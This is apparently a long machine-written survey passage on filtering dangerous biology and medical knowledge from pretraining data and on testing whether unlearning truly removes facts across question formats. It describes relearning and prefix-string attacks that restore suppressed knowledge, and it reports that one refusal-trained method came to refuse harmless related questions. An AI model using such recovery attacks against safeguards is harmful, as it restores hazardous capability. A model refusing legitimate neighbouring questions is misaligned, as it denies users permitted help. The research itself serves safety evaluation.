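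The keyword filter removed the model's entire advantage over guessing on fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 42% of it on multiple-choice questions. One likely reason is that partial knowledge helps on multiple choice, since a model that knows ordinary biology can rule out an implausible option without knowing the fact in question.

Another experiment supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data to suppress the knowledge further, but this often raised the filtered model's scores. They suspect the false documents made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the remaining margin on multiple choice may therefore depend little on the filtered facts.

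The filtered models could also have scored badly because they had seen fewer exam questions. To check, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice items that had been screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points, and the filtered one remained ten points behind.

The format of the test also affects how filtering compares with unlearning. The team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This unlearning method changes a model's activations on harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. It lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but fill-in-the-blank scores slightly less.

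These models had little knowledge even without filtering. The one trained on unfiltered data scored 53% on the full benchmark, compared with 72% for a Llama model of similar size that was trained on far more text. A stronger model might learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so the test does not show whether a filtered model could follow a difficult paper. They think companies that keep their weights private might benefit from this remaining ability, because they could let models search a database of the removed material only for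 trusted users.

### Can the filter recognise the topic in other formats?

The labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them might have learned to recognise the style of a paper. O'Brien and colleagues expected the same knowledge to appear in lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. They therefore had a Llama model rewrite every dangerous paper in the classifier's training data, and a sample of harmless biology papers, as an article, a lecture and a multiple-choice exam.

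| Examples of dangerous biology used to train the classifier | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 15,231 | 23% |
| Papers rewritten as articles, lectures or exams | 45,801 | 68% |
| Web documents that a Llama model labelled as dangerous | 6,485 | 10% |

The classifier was trained on the same content in four formats, which favored classifying by subject rather than style. It is unclear how much this helped, because a keyword list drawn only from papers determines which documents reach the classifier, and the strictest version filters by keywords alone.

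A keyword list can still work across formats, since "filoviruses" is the same word in a paper and in an exam. But it would miss a forum post that describes a technique in everyday language, or a short exam question with only one listed term. The list caught 98% of the dangerous documents in the researchers' tests, but these tests probably overstate how well it handles other formats. The researchers instructed the model to keep all technical terms in the articles and lectures, whereas people on a forum may not use them. A keyword search had also already flagged the web documents in the tests, so the tests could show little about what such a search misses.

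The filter also wrongly removed harmless documents more often in some formats than in others. Most of the documents it removed from the final mixture were papers and web pages, and the papers the researchers sampled were usually about medicine or virology. Most of the documents it removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, were false alarms, including a question about protecting computer code from copying. The filter also removed an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19 and a set of French translation exercises; its classifier had been trained only on English text.

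### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared document filtering with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

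A classifier gives each token a probability of being medical, based on the text on both sides, so it can tell a biological virus from a computer virus. The researchers then tried two treatments. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

They tested the largest models in three formats:

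| Test | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical research articles from PubMed | Equivalent to using about 30 times less computation | Equivalent to using over 7,000 times less, with token removal |
| Multiple-choice medical exams | Around chance on two exams | Around chance on the same exams, and lower than document filtering on one of them |
| Free answers to common health questions | A smaller decline | A large decline in correctness, relevance and coherence |

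The first row compares each filtered model with unfiltered ones. An unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-removal model did. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the free answers. Rathi and Radford report in their text that token filtering made these answers 10 times less correct, but in their chart's caption they report up to 20 times.

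For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model with document filtering also mentioned food, but attributed the illness to *Salmonella* and toxins from fungi. The model with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

### Why document filtering has less effect on free answers

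The main reason is probably that document filtering leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. The token classifier labeled at least some tokens as medical in 77% of the web pages, but the document classifier flagged only 18% of pages. So at least 59% of pages stayed in despite containing some medical text. At least 19% of all pages stayed in even though more than a tenth of their text was medical.

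The medical facts left in pages that pass the filter should help more with the free-answer questions than with the exams. The free-answer test uses health questions that people often search for online, such as whether doctors can cure lung cancer. A cooking or travel page may mention in passing that spoiled food causes botulism. The exams include questions from the US medical licensing exam, whose answers are more likely to appear only in medical pages, which the filter removes.

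The scoring may add to the difference between multiple-choice and free-answer results. Once a model is at chance on multiple choice, removing more knowledge can't lower its score, so two models with different amounts of knowledge can score the same. On free answers, a model that uses medical vocabulary but gets few facts right can still get credit for relevance and coherence.

The tests cover different facts, so the weaker effect on free answers is not clear evidence of a format gap. To separate format from difficulty, researchers would have to ask the exam questions without options or turn the search questions into multiple choice.

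Token filtering also does less harm to other subjects than document filtering does. In models with 521 million weights, the two methods raised the loss on medical text equally, but token filtering reduced ability on biology less. Half of the tokens in the pages the document classifier flagged were not medical, so dropping whole pages discards a lot of useful text.

Leftover text may also explain why document filtering was easier to undo than token removal. In the largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over unlearning, but they had deliberately filtered too much.

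Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning in *DETER* by running gradient ascent on medical text at intervals while pretraining a model on a filtered collection. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on PubMed text as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on that text. This loss measures how well a model predicts articles, so the result does not show how quickly the model would relearn to answer questions.

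### Removing only one kind of document

A developer might filter by document type instead of topic, for example by dropping all scientific papers. This would be simple because many training collections record each document's source. A brief literature search found no study that used this method to remove dangerous knowledge and then tested the model in several formats.

Some developers of biological models have excluded data by category. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. But these models learn mainly from biological sequences, so their training data has no equivalent of a textbook or forum that could supply the excluded knowledge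 in other words.

The closest study of text, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, is much broader. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights on different selections of data. For some models, they removed one kind of source, such as books or academic text, from a collection of 22 sources. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on question-answering datasets from many fields. Books and varied web text helped most, often more than text from the field the questions were about.

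This suggests that a model can answer many questions without training on specialised sources, but it is little evidence about whether the model can recall particular facts. Many of the datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, so they test reading as well as memory.

*Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of a BERT-like model, found that the kind of training text affected factual knowledge more than any other type of knowledge it tested. A model trained on Wikipedia learned the facts in the test faster than one trained on news. However, the test facts came from Wikipedia and may not have appeared in the news articles, so the comparison cannot show whether the difference came from the format of the sources or their content.

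The OLMo 2 experiments of Lee and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they compared models trained on the same documents in different formats. The rewritten versions helped more on multiple-choice questions, and the originals helped more on fill-in-the-blank prompts. So if textbooks and blogs repeat what a paper says, removing only the paper from training might weaken the model's ability to complete the paper's sentences without affecting its multiple-choice answers.

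Removing a collection of papers from the training data would leave copies of papers elsewhere in the data. O'Brien and colleagues found that scientific papers were a common source of relevant knowledge among the ordinary web pages their filter removed.

### Which documents supply an answer?

The effect of removing papers depends on whether a model's answers come from papers or from other documents. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) named the task of tracing answers to their sources in the training data "fact tracing" and built a benchmark for it. The benchmark includes invented facts that the researchers inserted into the training data so that they would know the source of those facts for certain.

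Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the answers of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, to pretraining documents. They ranked a sample of 5 million documents with influence functions, the method Grosse and colleagues had used to study word order. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 simple mathematical problems.

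The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. The models mostly relied on different documents for each factual question. For mathematical problems, the answers almost never appeared in the most influential documents, and a document that helped with one problem usually helped with others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, often in code.

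The factual percentages probably understate how often models learn an answer from a document that states it, because the sample covered only a small part of the training data. Each model also got half of the factual questions wrong. The larger model's lower figure is hard to interpret, since the two models shared only 16 of the 40 questions, and the questions a larger model gets wrong are likely to be about more obscure facts.

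A document can also influence an answer without stating it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched a collection of over 160 billion tokens for the text behind the answers of a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better than the paper's influence method at finding passages that stated a fact, but worse at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. These two kinds of passages overlapped more in larger models and after more training.

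These studies suggest three predictions about removing papers alone:

- A fact that appears only in papers, such as a measurement from one obscure experiment, should mostly disappear in every format. Few other documents could supply it.
- A fact that textbooks and exams repeat should survive, and the model may answer questions about it almost as well as before. Forums might preserve less, because *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable in training.
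- A skill, such as calculating a dose or planning an experiment, should be harder to remove than a single fact. If it resembles the mathematical problems, the model could learn the method from many documents, none of which contains the answer to the question.

O'Brien and colleagues' data for the final stage of training include the source of each document, so researchers could directly test which documents help a model answer which question formats. They could train one model without the flagged papers, another without the other flagged documents, and a third without either, then test all three on fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and free-answer questions.

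### Inferring facts from scattered hints

Even a filter that catches every document stating a fact might leave enough hints for the model to work it out. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that implied a fact without stating it. In one of their five tasks, the examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and named ones. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it.

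The models did this without writing out any reasoning. In some cases they succeeded after fine-tuning but failed when the same kind of examples were in the prompt. Models usually use facts better from the prompt than from their weights. The pattern reversed in these cases because the task required combining many examples rather than recalling one.

A filtered model may not be able to recover every fact this way. The fine-tuning examples all concerned the hidden information, whereas hints in ordinary training data would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The models also already knew about Paris and only had to connect it with the unnamed city. If a filter has removed every mention of orvelin, a model is unlikely to work out from general chemistry that orvelin changes colour at pH 6.2. A dangerous procedure made up of well-known steps would be easier to reconstruct.

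The results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with 6.9 billion weights gained little from combining hints during training, since its fill-in-the-blank score fell to chance. But their test required immediate answers. A model that reasons at length could combine hints while answering, even if it had not done so during training.

It is also unclear whether filtering works better or worse in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. But Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring unstated information. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend they observed could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few examples that get past a filter. As an early sign of how little text a model may need, they cite OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional phrases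 in English pages.

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. They also observe that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. One reason could be that filtering out a narrow topic leaves the rest of the field in the training data, and a model might be able to infer the missing facts from it.

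## How can a test tell missing knowledge from a mismatched question?

A test can tell missing knowledge from a mismatched question by comparing the model with one that never saw the facts, after giving both models practice in the question format. A single score is not enough because a model may fail a question for different reasons. Its weights may no longer hold the fact, they may hold it but the model no longer outputs it, or the model may never have learned to answer that kind of question. It may also answer correctly by guessing or by using a clue in the options.

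### Subtracting the guesses

Guessing raises multiple-choice scores but hardly helps a model that has to write the answer itself. The same loss of knowledge therefore causes a smaller relative drop on multiple choice, which can look like a format gap.

In Ye and colleagues' results for Llama 3, gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice score from 71.48 to 57.16, a drop of 14.32 points, or 20%. If guessing accounts for 25 of the original points, only 46.48 reflect knowledge, and the drop is 14.32/46.48, or 31%. On fill-in-the-blank prompts, the score fell from 77.46 to 39.54, or 49%. Guessing would thus explain about 11 of the 29 percentage points between the 20% and 49% drops.

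The retain-set score must also be corrected for guessing. On multiple choice it fell from 60.72 to 55.65, which is 8% of the raw score but 14% of the margin over guessing. Subtracting the retain-set drop from the forget-set drop leaves a selective effect of 17 percentage points on multiple choice and 28 on blanks. Without the correction, the multiple-choice effect was 12 points.

The correction assumes that every item has four options and that a model without the fact is equally likely to choose any of them. The scores are the probabilities the model gives to the right answer, but the correction treats them as the share of questions answered correctly. A model without the fact gives the right letter a probability of 25% only if it puts nearly all its probability on the four letters. A model that has learned to refuse puts some probability on other tokens, so its score can fall below 25% even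 if it still has the knowledge.

The true floor could also be higher than 25. If it were about 42, the multiple-choice drop in Llama 3 would equal the drop on blanks. In Mistral 7B, where gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice score only from 68.19 to 66.12, the floor would have to be about 63 for the two drops to be equal.

### Clues in the options

A floor above 40% is quite possible. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice benchmark on dangerous biology. They also gave three larger models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing.

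The researchers dropped those 405 questions and used the other 868 for their main multiple-choice test. The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on the dropped questions and 43.2% on the rest.

Models did not answer the dropped questions from clues alone, however. One of the filtered models scored 56.8% on them and 33.9% on the rest, which was 16.5 and 9.3 points lower than without filtering. If a model needed only a clue such as length, removing biology from its training data should have made little difference. Some of the right options are probably recognisable as true statements about biology even without the question. Dropping such items makes it harder to score well by using clues, but it also removes some of the better-known facts from the test.

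A model that never saw the facts is a better baseline than either 25% or a cleaned-up test, because it can use the same clues as the model under test.

### Taking the options away

O'Brien and colleagues also built a fill-in-the-blank version of the benchmark. They had OpenAI's o3 model identify questions that make no sense without the options, such as those where one option is "Both A and C". This excluded 197 questions and left 1,076. For each possible answer *a*, they computed the average log-probability of its tokens:

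score(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by n, short answers would have an advantage, because each extra token lowers the total.

This change of format lowers scores even before any unlearning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice benchmark, 64.6% on the 868 harder questions and 46.3% on the fill-in-the-blank questions. The question sets differ somewhat, so format is not the only cause. Still, a developer who ran only the fill-in-the-blank questions after unlearning, and compared the result with a published multiple-choice score, would wrongly attribute a 26-point gap to the method when that gap existed before unlearning.

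Fill-in-the-blank questions also leave little room to measure a loss of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 36.3% on them, only 11 points above chance.

### Practice in the format of the test

Extra multiple-choice training raised the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models by about the same small amount, so lack of practice with the format did not explain the filtered model's low scores. The researchers suggest that the gains were small because both models had already trained on Flan, a collection of 28.6 million documents with instructions and answers, many of them in multiple-choice form. The result therefore applies to models that have already had plenty of practice, and the researchers did not run this check on other formats.

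The control matters far more for a model that has read the facts but has never seen a question. Such a model might complete every sentence in a paper correctly, yet respond to a question about the paper with another paragraph of prose. On multiple choice, it might not produce a letter. It would then score as low as a model that had never read the paper, whether or not unlearning had worked. A few practice questions about other facts can teach the model what an answer looks like without revealing the facts in the test.

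Even after fine-tuning on questions about half of the invented people, Allen-Zhu and Li's models answered only about one question in ten correctly. So a wrong answer after such training can still mean either that the fact is missing or that the model has stored it in a way the question can't reach. Giving the model the start of the original document and letting it continue helps to separate these cases, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite facts from the biographies that they failed to give when questioned.

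### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Practice questions about facts that nobody tried to remove can't rule out suppression. Relearning tests instead use facts from the forget set. The tester divides these facts at random into two groups, retrains the model on one, and tests it on the other. If the facts are independent, the first group contains no information about the second, so any answers that come back must have been in the weights.

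Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed this into a standard test. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that the training data had said so. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

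I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity helps to predict the other.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They made Llama 3 unlearn facts it knew from pretraining, including the years of historical events and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts as multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. For each of three unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient difference, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had only been suppressed.

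The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have only 83% of the original's margin over guessing. Correcting for guesses makes a larger difference when the ratio is low. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then used gradient difference to remove them, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% would therefore mean that almost none of the knowledge was left.

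Some researchers suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts before removing them.

The birthdays also show how easily a flaw in the data can change the result. In an early version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten information. After the researchers removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the information unlearned with gradient difference.

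Deeb and Roger checked that the test could detect suppression by building a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The test could still miss suppression that works separately for each fact, because retraining on one fact would then not restore the others.

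### When retraining teaches the facts again

Recovered accuracy is evidence of suppression only if the retraining could not have taught the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that training on some facts can raise accuracy on others even when the facts look independent. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these invented writers beforehand. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model pick the right option.

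Researchers can solve this problem, as in the birthday experiment, by giving the same retraining to a model that never saw the facts. Only recovery beyond what that model gains is evidence of suppression.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to attacks that search for a string of text that brings back forgotten answers when placed before a question. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and getting 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions right takes about 1,430, so the string could in principle contain the answers. But 1,500 bits is only the most the string could hold, and the search in the attack they discuss used fewer than ten questions. It is hard to see where the answers to all the others could have come from, except the model's weights.

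Their results for this attack also depended on how they measured the model's answer. The string restored nearly all of the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the option letters, but helped little when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text. Two testers who each used only one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

### The format of the retraining data

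Deeb and Roger varied the format of the unlearning data but tested only with multiple-choice questions, so they had no second test format with which to measure a format gap. They unlearned facts from plain sentences and used multiple choice for both retraining and testing, since unlearning should remove facts and not just one way of writing them. When they changed the format of the unlearning data in a further experiment, gradient difference worked best with multiple-choice questions when only the answer counted towards the loss. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was only related to the facts in the test.

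Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied the content of the retraining data but did not compare query formats. They used gradient ascent to make the model Yi-6B unlearn research abstracts and code over 100 successive requests, which reduced its accuracy on that material from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained it on different texts, each time with as much data as the forget set contained.

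| Retraining data | Accuracy on the forget set with 10% of the data | With all of the data |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set itself | 67.3% | 79.2% |
| Text from the retain set | 0.1% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.0% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts. But a model can probably predict much of an abstract or a program from general knowledge of the language, which unlearning had also destroyed. Without a model that never saw the forget set for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 65.7% is recovered memory and how much is recovered general knowledge. Rewording the prompts restored almost nothing (0.03%), but that result is also hard to interpret because the model was so badly damaged.

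The same damage can make a relearning test look like proof of erasure. With a higher learning rate, Xu and colleagues' model regained only 2.1% on the forget set, but also only 1.8% on the retain set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tests for such damage on both text close to the forgotten topic and general text. RMU left Llama 3.1 8B's ability to predict Wikipedia text unchanged, but raised its perplexity about a hundredfold on text related to the forgotten topic that it should have kept. As a control when comparing methods, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) retrains each model from a point where both have lost about the same accuracy on the forget set.

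Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned dangerous biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from papers, then retrained each on harmless material in each format. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. The two models also differed in unlearning method (NPO or RMU), so only the pattern across all four combinations of model and retraining format suggests that format affects recovery.

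Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a similar effect within a single format. They made Llama 2 unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining on two kinds of questions. One kind asked for other details about the same authors, and the other asked for different authors' full names in nearly the same words as the test. Under three unlearning methods, retraining on the similarly worded questions recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it recovered names within a few updates, while retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none.

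Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. The direction of the questions may also matter. The test gave an author's birthplace and birth date and asked for the name, while the questions about the same authors gave the name and asked for a detail. Given the reversal curse, practice on those questions would probably not help much on the test.

A relearning test can fail to reveal knowledge the model still has because the retraining data is in the wrong format. If retraining on papers doesn't recover a fact, the tester should also retrain on questions before concluding that the fact is gone.

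### A design that would isolate the format gap

The controls above fit into one experiment:

1. Invent a set of independent facts and write each one in every format of interest.
2. Train one model on documents that state the facts and an otherwise identical model on the same data without them.
3. Give both models a few training examples in each query format, about facts that are not in the test.
4. Test both models in every format, and drop any format in which the first model does no better than the second.
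5. Unlearn the facts in one format, then repeat the tests on the forget set and on closely related facts that the model should keep.
6. Retrain both models on half of the forgotten facts, once in each format, and test them on the other half.

The practice in step 3 has to come before unlearning. Practice afterwards could revive suppressed answers, as the matching questions did for Yoon and colleagues, and the test would then measure removal and recovery together.

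The invented scores below show how to read the results. Suppose the developer used direct questions for unlearning, and retraining did not change the scores of the model that never saw the facts.

| Model | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 2% | 30% | 1% |
| Saw the facts, before unlearning | 82% | 90% | 4% |
| After unlearning | 10% | 66% | 2% |
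| After unlearning and retraining | 66% | 84% | 3% |

Seeing the facts raised scores on direct questions by 80 points, and unlearning removed 72 of those points, or 90%. On multiple choice, it removed 24 of 60, or 40%, so the format gap is 50 percentage points. After retraining, only 20% of the advantage was still missing on direct questions and 10% on multiple choice, so most of the apparent removal was suppression. The code column can't be used to judge unlearning, because the model could hardly write the programs even before unlearning.

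Such an experiment needs many facts. Deeb and Roger calculate that two runs with 157 questions each leave an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points either way. Reducing this to 2 points would take about 2,400 questions in each format. The uncertainty in the removed share is even larger, because that share is calculated by dividing by the model's advantage.

Joshi and colleagues' 2024 study had several of these elements. They tested the model on the same invented authors in several formats and knew how it scored before it learned about them. But they trained it only on ordinary questions, so it had no matching practice in the other formats.

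For real facts, researchers can rarely find a model that differs only in not having been trained on them. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture and suggest using them to study unlearning. A researcher could unlearn dangerous biology from the unfiltered model and use the filtered one as the floor. But the filtered model still contains some of this knowledge, so the floor would be too high and would make removal look more complete than it was.

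## Which methods make removal hold across formats, and at what cost?

The best-supported way to make removal hold across formats is to put more kinds of questions in the forget set. In a test on 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, NPO unlearning with only direct questions left 92% of the facts recoverable through reversed questions. Adding reversed questions to the forget set cut that to zero. The same change barely helped RMU, which still left 96% recoverable.

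Other approaches don't require developers to list formats in advance. Redirecting the model's concept of a person removes more knowledge than ordinary unlearning does, but the model still retains much more of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions than questions in other formats. Confining a topic to removable weights, or training a new model to imitate an unlearned one, makes knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning, but that is a different test from querying the model in another format.

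These methods can also cost a model knowledge it should keep, and other facts about the same subject are most at risk.

### Three ways to ask for one fact

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces SUITE, a collection of questions for removing four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has three kinds of question:

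- **Direct:** "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- **Reversed:** "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- **Indirect:** a question about how far into its flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, which the model can answer only after working out which disaster that was.

The forget set contains direct and reversed questions, while indirect questions appear only in the test. Every question comes in ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude wrote the training versions and Gemini wrote the test versions, so a model could not pass by learning one writer's style.

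A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of its questions reveals it. This suits a safety test, because a user can keep rewording a question until one version works. But it also gives the model many chances to guess correctly. The reversed questions about a topic all have the topic itself as their answer, and a model guessing the name of a space shuttle has only a few to choose from. Because the answer is always the same, a model that has merely stopped producing the word "Challenger" passes all 25 reversed questions.

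### Unlearning with direct questions alone

To find out what the additional questions contribute, the researchers built a reduced version of SUITE that follows the design of an earlier dataset. Its forget set contains only direct questions, including paraphrased and fill-in-the-blank versions. They used both the full and reduced versions to remove knowledge of the Challenger disaster from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

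The table includes JensUn++, which comes from the same paper and trains the model to refuse. The middle columns give the share of facts that at least one question revealed, with each fact counting for four percentage points. The last column gives the model's accuracy on questions it should still be able to answer.

| Method and forget set | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Retained knowledge |
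|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference, direct only | 0% | 12% | 8% | 23.8% |
| Gradient difference, full SUITE | 4% | 4% | 0% | 45.2% |
| NPO, direct only | 16% | 28% | 92% | 40.8% |
| NPO, full SUITE | 8% | 12% | 0% | 39.8% |
| RMU, direct only | 4% | 80% | 100% | 46.9% |
| RMU, full SUITE | 8% | 68% | 96% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++, direct only | 0% | 0% | 4% | 47.1% |
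| JensUn++, full SUITE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |

The direct-only rows show whether removing a fact in one direction also removes it in the other. With NPO, the share of facts within reach fell by 83% for direct questions and by 8% for reversed ones, a transfer ratio of about 0.1. With RMU, the ratio was zero. We would expect both results if the model stores the two directions separately.

With the other two methods, removal carried over almost completely across formats, but both had side effects. Gradient difference also removed more than half of the knowledge the model should have kept. JensUn++ did little harm overall, but the model could no longer answer any of the test's questions about the shuttle's earlier history. It had apparently learned to refuse all questions about the shuttle, including those about the disaster from either direction.

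In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) found a similar gap with facts from Wikidata, a public database. They used only direct questions to unlearn the facts, then measured how much the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones. When they applied NPO to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, overlap fell by 61% on direct questions and by 12% on reversed ones, a transfer of about 0.2.

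NEDS, proposed in the same study, adds a term to NPO that protects ten neighbouring facts for each fact it removes. In Mistral 7B, both methods removed almost everything that direct questions could retrieve. NEDS kept more of the other knowledge, with an overlap of 0.84 against 0.72 for NPO, but it removed only 31% of the overlap on reversed questions, against 58% for NPO. This fits the idea that protecting related knowledge can confine removal to the format in the forget set. In Llama 3, NEDS removed far more than NPO on reversed questions, but this comparison is less informative because NPO had removed much less from Llama 3 to begin with.

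### Adding reversed questions

When the forget set includes reversed questions, a low score on them shows only that the method removed what it trained on. Only the indirect questions then test whether removal transfers to another kind of question.

By that test, the full SUITE data helped NPO. After direct-only training, indirect questions revealed three facts that direct questions did not, compared with one after training on the full set. For RMU, the number fell only from 19 to 15. The full version also has a much broader retain set, so the reversed questions may not account for all of the improvement.

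NPO's result of zero on reversed questions is also a best case, because the researchers chose each method's settings on the Challenger topic. When they used NPO to remove all four topics one after another, reversed questions could still recover 20% of the facts, and 29% could be recovered by at least one question.

How developers combine the forget and retain sets also matters. The researchers paired each forget question with a retain question in the same form, such as one fill-in-the-blank question with another, so the model could not use the form to tell which knowledge to drop. Without this pairing, the share of facts still recoverable rose from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 4% to 40% for gradient difference.

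### Why RMU does badly here

RMU's failure is surprising given its success on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, but the difference may come from vocabulary. The researchers asked the models ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which company makes the car of that name. After direct-only training, the RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When the researchers wrote "challenger" with a lowercase c, it gave readable answers, including the correct "Dodge".

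RMU's disruption therefore depended on one word in one spelling. Reversed and indirect questions leave that word out, so they avoid it. In WMDP, by contrast, the papers and the questions use the same technical terms.

This doesn't fully explain why RMU also failed after training on reversed questions. Those questions consist mostly of ordinary words that also appear in the retain set, and RMU's second loss term keeps activations on retain text from changing, so RMU may have little left to change. Stronger training did not solve the problem. At ten times the chosen learning rate, 76% of the facts could still be recovered with reversed questions, while accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, had dropped from 58% to 23.5%, slightly below chance.

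### Losing facts that should stay

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses "over-forgetting" to mean the loss of knowledge outside the target, and SUITE measures it at several distances from the topic. The closest questions concern the same subject, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. Others have the same form as a forget question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. A third group shares a word with the topic, such as how deep the ocean is at Challenger Deep.

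The table gives accuracy on these questions after direct-only training.

| Questions | Before | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated facts, same sentence form | 36% | 6% | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Unrelated facts, shared word | 70% | 42% | 58% | 56% | 70% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 64% | 85% | 84% | 87% |

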